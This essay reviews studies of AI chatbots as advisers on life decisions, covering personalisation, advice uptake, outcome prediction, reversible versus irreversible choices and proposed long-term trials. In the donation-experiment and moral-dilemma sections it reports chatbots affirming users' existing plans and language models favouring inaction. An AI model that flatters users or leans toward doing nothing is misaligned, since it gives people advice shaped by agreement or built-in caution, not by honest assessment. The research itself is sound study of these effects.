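In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied repeated use, which a single conversation can't show. They had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15–20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. In one group, the chatbot had no information about the person. In another, it received summaries of the previous days' conversations, and in a third, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

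The groups did not differ in how much people regretted their decisions during the study or the information they had shared. This is only mildly reassuring, because few decisions about a relationship go wrong within five days and the analysis covers only people who completed every session. Nearly 10% of those who finished the first session dropped out later, and they may have included the people with the most regrets.

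This result conflicts with the UK trial on whether personal information makes people more willing to take advice. After the first session, both groups with a personalised chatbot reported taking less of its advice than the group whose chatbot was not personalised. The questionnaire group then narrowed the gap over the week. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too early. But on the first day the memory group's chatbot had no memories to use, only instructions on how to personalise its answers, so those instructions may explain the difference. The two studies also asked people about taking advice at different times. The UK figure is the better guide to what people go on to do, although it relies on their own reports and the effect was only four percentage points.

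Chatbot use may also have a harmful effect that builds up. After five days, people who had used the unpersonalised chatbot or the one with memories were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Each conversation with a chatbot could slightly weaken Ana's habit of talking things over with friends. People who used the questionnaire-based chatbot showed no such decline, so the effect may depend on the design. It may also have nothing to do with AI, since no group went without a chatbot for the week.

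### Following advice without being changed by it

Three quarters of people in the UK trial said they followed the AI's advice, but *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that AI advice had no clear effect on what people did with real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. After exclusions, 572 people remained, including those who acted as advisers.

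| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Adviser affirmed the person's plan | 87% | 47% | – |
| Average amount suggested, if any | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |

People in the study found the AI much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the differences in donations were small enough to be due to chance. The AI may still have affected donations, since on these figures talking to it could have lowered them by up to £10 or raised them by up to £1.

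One explanation is that the AI mostly went along with what people already wanted. When the researchers asked the model directly how it would split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, but in conversation it suggested giving about as much as a human adviser would. An adviser that agrees with everyone can score very well on whether people follow its advice, even if it changes no one's decision. Suppose 100 people each have a job offer, and 70 already intend to accept and 30 to refuse. If the adviser tells each of them to do what they intended, all 100 will follow its advice without any of them acting differently because of it.

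Some of the 75.6% in the UK trial may also have already planned to do what they were advised. Even in the hobby group, most people reported following advice. But Luettgau and colleagues also found that people were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which would be odd if they were only reporting what they had planned anyway. The stakes in the two experiments also differ, since giving away part of a prize one will probably never win matters much less than a health problem. People also have less need for advice about how much to give, because most already know how generous they feel.

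Maier and colleagues also question Cheng and colleagues' evidence that AI is more flattering than people. The human answers in that comparison came mostly from Reddit, where users tend to be argumentative. Maier and colleagues still found the AI more flattering when they compared it with ordinary people giving advice in live conversations. The flattery therefore seems well established, and the disagreement is about its effects. Flattery made people less willing to make up after a quarrel, but it had no clear effect on how they divided a prize. An adviser's agreement may matter more when someone is angry and wants to hear that she is right.

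### Predicting how one life will go

If waiting to see the results takes too long, an adviser could try to forecast them. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test of such forecasts, the Fragile Families Challenge. The organisers gave 160 research teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, and whether the family had suffered material hardship, been evicted, or had a parent lose a job or enter job training.

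The teams built their models on families whose outcomes they could see. The organisers then scored the predictions for other families:

R² = 1 − (model's total squared error) / (total squared error from guessing the average every time)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple formula with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well.

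Suppose Ana's adviser could predict people's satisfaction with life in five years as well as the best teams predicted grades. If satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale, an adviser who guessed the average for everyone would typically be wrong by 2 points. With an R² of 0.2, the adviser would typically be wrong by 2 × √0.8, or about 1.8 points. With an R² of 0.05, the typical error would be 1.95 points.

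The teams used survey answers and the methods of several years ago, whereas an adviser may have years of a person's messages. Better data can improve predictions of some outcomes. *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens et al., 2024) describes a model trained on people's records in Danish national registers, which were treated like sentences in a language. The model predicted early death better than earlier methods did. Language models have done less well at predicting more ordinary behaviour. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng et al., 2025), models were given a large set of each person's survey answers and predicted the same person's responses in 19 new studies. The average correlation between prediction and response was only about 0.2. Events years later are probably harder to predict than answers to questions.

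People with experience of giving advice can also forecast its effects. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked teachers, fitness coaches, counsellors and others to rank replies to requests for help with self-discipline. The replies were popular ones from Reddit and ones from two AI models, and the raters didn't know which were which. They preferred the AI replies, and by a wider margin when they judged the likely long-term benefit. Those judgments were only expectations, because nobody followed up with the people who had asked for help. Small changes in how the researchers asked the question also affected which AI model ranked higher.

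### How much prediction does advice need?

Ana's adviser has a harder task than the teams in the challenge, who had to predict what would happen to a family. The adviser has to predict how Ana's life abroad would differ from her life at home, when she will live only one of the two.

The task is easier in other ways. Ana can email her employer to find out whether its policy would let her come back. The notice period is in her contract, and her partner's right to work abroad depends on published visa rules. An adviser can find out these things without predicting how anyone's life will go, and they bear on some of the largest costs she left out of her question.

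The adviser can also help without knowing which people will regret moving, because a model with a low R² can still give reliable rates for groups. If 30% of people in Ana's position come home within two years, that figure helps her decide how much to spend on keeping her flat.

Forecasts work worst for rare disasters. Suppose 1 in 100 people who move ends up in serious trouble, and an adviser correctly flags 80% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else. Of 10,000 people, it flags 80 who are heading for trouble and 990 who are not, so more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. That would justify telling everyone it flags how to prepare for the worst, since a short warning takes little time to read, but not advising them all against moving.

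### A study that would settle the question

Researchers could randomise the advice without randomising the choice. They would recruit people who are about to make a decision that is hard to reverse, such as leaving a permanent job or moving abroad, and assign them to four groups:

| Group | What people receive |
|---|---|
| No adviser supplied | Whatever help they would have found anyway |
| Stated question only | A correct answer to what they ask |
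| Longer answer | The same answer, with further detail on the same subject |
| Later costs | The same answer, with questions about the way back, gradual losses and other people affected |

The longer answer controls for the possibility that people think harder about a decision simply because an adviser spent more time on it. If only the fourth group does better, the improvement probably comes from what the adviser raised.

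The study should last at least five years, with questionnaires after one month, six months and then every year. A shorter study could miss gradual harm like Ana's worsening sleep and weakening friendships, which take years to outweigh her raise.

Researchers would record what each person decided, whether she later tried to reverse it, and what she lost by trying. They would also track savings, sleep, time with friends and satisfaction with life, and ask partners separately, with everyone's consent. They would list serious harms in advance, such as bankruptcy, homelessness and hospital admission, and check for these in official records where people agreed to it, because those who fare worst are the most likely to stop answering questionnaires. Each person would describe at the start what mattered most to her. The researchers could then judge the result by those values as well as by the ones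 she holds five years later.

They should compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other, whether or not people took the advice. Otherwise, as in the UK trial, it would be hard to separate the effect of good advice from the motivation of the people who took it. Comparing whole groups makes the effects look small. If mentioning later costs changes one decision in ten, and each changed decision improves satisfaction by one point, the group's average rises by only 0.1. By the rule of thumb used earlier for randomised tests, with a standard deviation of 2, each group would need 6,400 people at the end, or about 9,100 at the start if 30% dropped out. Detecting a rise in serious harm from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 would take about 24,000 people per group.

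A large AI company could find that many people. Anthropic's sample contained nearly 10,000 requests for guidance about work and careers, although most were probably about smaller decisions. Such a company would replace its chatbot several times before the study ended, but this matters less if the study tests a rule about what to mention and each new version follows it.

The study could also test how well the adviser predicts results. Before each person decides, the adviser would forecast her results, and researchers would make a second forecast using a simple formula based on four facts, perhaps her savings, her right to return, her partner's prospects and whether she has lived abroad before. If the adviser's forecasts proved much more accurate after five years, there would be a case for building detailed models of each user's life. If the formula's forecasts were just as accurate, an adviser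 could base Ana's forecast on those four facts alone.

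## Are people better off when they keep their options open?

When staying and going look about equally good, an adviser that can't forecast Ana's life could recommend whichever choice she can reverse. Penalizing lost options has this effect, and so does a presumption like the one in the pension rules. But it isn't obvious that this makes people better off, and some of the best-known experiments suggest that people are already too cautious.

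### Letting a coin decide

No researcher can order people to resign or divorce. Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, got round this by finding people who couldn't make up their minds and offering to toss a coin for them. In January 2013 he opened a website, which he advertised mainly to followers of *Freakonomics*, the book he co-wrote, and its podcast and blog. It worked like this:

1. A visitor picked a question, such as "Should I quit my job?", and said how happy she was and how likely she was to make the change.
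2. She could name a friend or relative to answer surveys about her. About 30% did.
3. The site tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually told her to make the change within two months, and tails told her to leave things as they were for at least that long.
4. Levitt surveyed her and the friend two months and six months later.

In about a year he collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 762 about moving. He classed ten of the questions as important, based on ratings from people outside the experiment.

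Six months later, people who had made an important change were about one point happier on a ten-point scale than people who hadn't. That alone proves little, because people who make changes differ from those who don't. In this study they were younger and less often married, for example. But the coin fell at random, so the heads and tails groups were alike on average beforehand. Levitt could therefore estimate:

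effect of changing = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

On important questions, people whose coin landed heads were about 11 percentage points more likely to make the change. The estimated effect of changing was 2.15 points of happiness, which corresponds to a gap of only about 0.24 points between everyone who got heads and everyone who got tails. The estimate is larger because the formula attributes the whole gap to the 11 in every 100 people whose choice the coin altered. At two months, the estimate was 0.55 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

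If people weigh such choices correctly, those who can't decide should do about equally well either way. The undecided people in Levitt's study did better by changing, and he suggests that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices. His results for individual questions are much less certain. The margins of error here come from his standard errors.

| Question | Extra people who changed after heads, per 100 | Effect on happiness at six months | 95% margin |
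|---|---|---|---|
| All important questions | 11 | +2.2 | 0.9 to 3.4 |
| Quit my job | 7 | +5.2 | 0.7 to 9.7 |
| Break up | 16 | +2.7 | 0.2 to 5.2 |
| Move | 9 | +3.2 | −2.3 to 8.6 |
| Go back to school | 13 | 0.0 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Have a child | 19 | −0.5 | −3.0 to 2.1 |

The figure for quitting a job is too large to take literally. The coin influenced only seven people in 100, so the formula multiplies any random difference between the groups by about 14. The result for moving, which is closest to Ana's question, is compatible with either a large benefit or considerable harm. We can learn almost nothing about parenthood from the result for children, because nobody who started trying after the toss could have had a baby by the last survey.

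### How far to trust the result

The participants were mostly young, male and highly educated, and many were fans of Levitt's work. They were also willing to let a coin settle a major decision. If such people tend to put off changes they obviously need to make, the study would overstate how much others gain from changing. Levitt replies that if that were so, a benefit should have appeared within two months. This isn't fully convincing, because someone who has just left a partner or a job may need longer to feel better.

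The six-month estimate for important questions uses 2,874 responses from about 8,000 coin tosses. Some people never received a second survey because the study ended. Levitt used the friends' answers to check whether the missing responses biased the results. An earlier version of the paper, *Heads or Tails* (Levitt 2016), reports that people who had made a change and were happy were especially likely to reply, which exaggerated the simple comparison at six months by about 20%. Levitt found no sign that happy people replied more often after heads than after tails, which would have biased the coin-based estimate more.

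Participants also rated their own happiness, and someone who has left a partner may not want to admit it was a mistake. The friends' ratings gave much the same result in the simple comparison, which is reassuring. But there were too few of them to repeat the coin analysis precisely, so they don't confirm that the changes made people happier.

The method also assumes that the coin affects happiness only through the choice. Suppose that getting heads made everyone 0.1 points happier six months later, whether or not they made the change, perhaps because it made a change feel permissible. Dividing by 0.112 would add about 0.9 points to the estimated benefit, which is over two fifths of the total. A lasting effect of this kind seems unlikely, but even a tiny one would distort the estimate.

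For an adviser, the main limitation is that Levitt compared changing with staying, not irreversible choices with reversible ones. Someone who leaves a job can often find another as good, while staying may mean losing an offer permanently. Six months is also too short to detect harm that builds up slowly, like the damage to Ana's sleep and friendships. The study is therefore decent evidence against telling undecided people to stay where they are, but much weaker evidence for telling them to make choices they can't reverse.

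### Posters, photographs and second thoughts

Keeping a choice open can make people less satisfied with it. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, taught Harvard students to print photographs, then asked each of them to keep one of two favourite prints and give up the other. Some students could swap the prints over the next few days, while the rest had to stick with their choice. Students who couldn't swap grew fonder of the print they had kept than students who could. Only one student swapped, and the researchers left that student out of the analysis. Other students predicted that the chance to swap would make no difference to how they felt.

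Gilbert and Ebert ran a second experiment to rule out the possibility that students who knew they couldn't swap had chosen more carefully. Students ranked nine art posters and chose between their third and fourth favourites to take home. They learned whether they could exchange the poster within a month only after they had chosen. Fifteen minutes later, students with a final choice ranked their poster about 0.7 places higher on average, while those who could exchange it ranked it no higher than before. Yet when the researchers described both versions to 89 other students, 66% preferred the one that allowed exchanges.

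Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people try to change what they dislike, and look for its good points only when they can't change it. For example, a buyer who can still return a car keeps noticing how cramped it is.

The experiments were very small, with 25 students reporting their actual feelings about the photographs and 29 about the posters. Later work mostly agrees with their findings. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility An Empirical Overview* (2016) describes the earlier research as unequivocal that people are less satisfied and feel more regret after reversible decisions. One experiment in *Keeping one's options open* found that making a reversible decision also reduced people's working memory, perhaps because they were still thinking about the decision.

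"Unequivocal" seems too strong, though. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset* describes a later poster experiment in which people who usually settle for a good enough option were more satisfied with a final choice, but people who look for the best one were happier when they could change their minds. No one appears to have published a large preregistered repeat of the original experiments.

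These results don't carry over easily to emigration. Gilbert and Ebert say that being able to change one's mind may well increase satisfaction when people know little about the home, job or spouse they must choose. In the economists' version of Ana's move, a free right to return made going worth 40 units instead of 20. She would be better off without that right only if wondering whether to use it reduced this value by more than 20 units, twice what she gains in her first year abroad. Hardly anything can go wrong when choosing a poster, so even slight restlessness can outweigh the benefit of being able to exchange it.

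If Ana's right to return ended on a fixed date, she might settle down afterwards, though perhaps not completely. In the photography experiment, the difference in liking persisted after the chance to swap had passed, but the later difference was only marginally significant.

### Regret after sterilisation

People don't always come to terms with what they can't change, so irreversible choices can cause lasting regret. Sterilisation is a useful test case because it is meant to be permanent and researchers have followed patients for many years. *Poststerilization Regret* (Hillis, Marchbanks and colleagues, 1999) reports on 11,232 American women who had their tubes tied between 1978 and 1987. Within 14 years, about 20% of those who were 30 or younger at the operation had expressed regret in a follow-up interview, compared with about 6% of those who were older.

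A regret rate of one in five among the younger women is high for an operation that is so hard to reverse. It doesn't contradict Gilbert and Ebert, because most of the women expressed no regret, and people can adapt well on average even if a minority does not. But it shows that how people feel about a poster over fifteen minutes is a poor guide to how they feel about a choice that affects the rest of their lives.

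The 20% describes only women who had the operation, so it can't show whether doctors should refuse younger women or make them wait. Suppose 100 women aged 28 ask for the operation. If doctors operate on all of them, about 20 will later express regret. If doctors refuse them all, some will eventually be relieved, and others will regret that they couldn't get the operation, perhaps after a pregnancy they didn't want. Refusal would lead to twice as many regrets as operating if 40 women regret being turned away, but only a quarter as many if five do. The severity of the regret matters too, since a passing wish for another child is different from years of grief.

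Surveying women whom doctors had refused wouldn't be enough, because doctors may turn away those who seem least certain. A fair comparison would need women who were similar when they asked.

The effect of delay needs a separate comparison, because a woman who asks at 28 would not necessarily have the older women's 6% risk if she waited until 35. Women who first ask at 35 may have different families and plans, and they have fewer fertile years left in which to change their minds. Some of the 28-year-olds would benefit from delay because they would drop the idea while they waited, but others would become pregnant or spend seven years using contraception they dislike.

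Age is still worth mentioning to someone who is deciding, but intuition about who will regret an operation can be badly wrong. Hillis and colleagues found that women who had never given birth had one of the lowest rates of regret, about 6%. An adviser that assumed these women were the most likely to regret the operation would give its strongest warnings to one of the groups least likely to regret it.

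### Chatbots that prefer inaction

A designer who wants an adviser to be cautious should first check whether it already favours acting or doing nothing. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans a set of realistic dilemmas. In those that required a choice between following a moral rule and producing the better outcome, the models showed a stronger *omission bias* than people did, meaning that they more often favoured doing nothing over acting.

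In a second experiment, most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of the biases.

Companies have since replaced the models in the study, and a moral dilemma differs from a decision about one's own career. Chatbots giving personal advice may instead favour whatever the user already wants, as the AI did in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues. A chatbot could therefore encourage an impulsive person to resign and a nervous one to stay.

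To separate these tendencies, researchers could write 100 cases in which going and staying are equally good, then ask about each in two ways. Suppose an adviser gives these answers:

| Question | Yes | No | Cases in which it recommends going |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Should I go?" | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| "Should I stay?" | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The adviser recommends going in 40% of answers overall, ten percentage points below an even split, so it leans towards staying. The wording of the question also affects its advice: it recommends going 20 points less often when "no" means staying than when "no" means going. Adding a sentence about which option the person prefers would test whether the adviser flatters people by recommending what they want.

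A cautious objective could then strengthen a bias the adviser already has. When Ana's first year abroad was worth 25, moving at once was worth 35 and waiting was worth 30, so she should have gone. Suppose training has led the adviser to undervalue any active choice by three units, and a designer deducts another four because the move is irreversible. Either deduction alone leaves moving ahead, at 32 or 31. Together they reduce it to 28, and the adviser tells her to wait. If Ana is also too attached to her present life, as Levitt's participants may have been, she is unlikely to question that advice.

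### Why valuable options may not deserve extra weight

Arguments for cautious advisers often run together three claims:

- **Options have value.** Someone who will learn more later can gain from being able to act on it.
- **People undervalue their options.** Left to themselves, they give them up too readily.
- **An adviser should add weight to options.** It should favour reversible choices beyond what its best estimate of the consequences supports.

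The value of keeping options open follows from the mathematics of quasi-option value, which is never negative. Gilbert and Ebert found a drawback that the formula leaves out, but it would have to be large to cancel the benefit in a decision like Ana's.

Whether people undervalue options probably depends on the choice. The poster experiments suggest that people overvalue the right to change their minds about small things. The coin-toss study suggests that undecided people stay where they are too often, but this would mean they overvalue their options only if staying keeps those options open. The sterilisation figures show that some women give up an option they later want, but without a comparison group, the figures can't show that these women judged badly at the time.

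None of these studies tests whether an adviser should add weight, since none involved an adviser that did so. That claim doesn't follow from the other two claims either. If Ana undervalues her old post because she wrongly thinks she can return to it, telling her the facts may correct the mistake without any added weight. Correcting a model that leaves out later decisions is different from adding weight, because it only completes the estimate.

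An experiment could test this by giving people who face a close decision the same facts and varying only the recommendation. The adviser would recommend the option it estimated to be better to a random half of them. It would recommend the more reversible option to the rest, unless the alternative was clearly better. The study would need to include people who can easily reverse a move, such as those with a guaranteed right to return, as well as people like Ana, for whom staying is easier to reverse. Researchers could follow everyone up as in the five-year study of later costs.

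If the cautious adviser helped both the people it encouraged to move and those it encouraged to stay, that would support giving extra weight to keeping options open. If it helped the first group and hurt the second, the benefit would come from overcoming people's reluctance to change, and a general preference for reversible choices would be a mistake.
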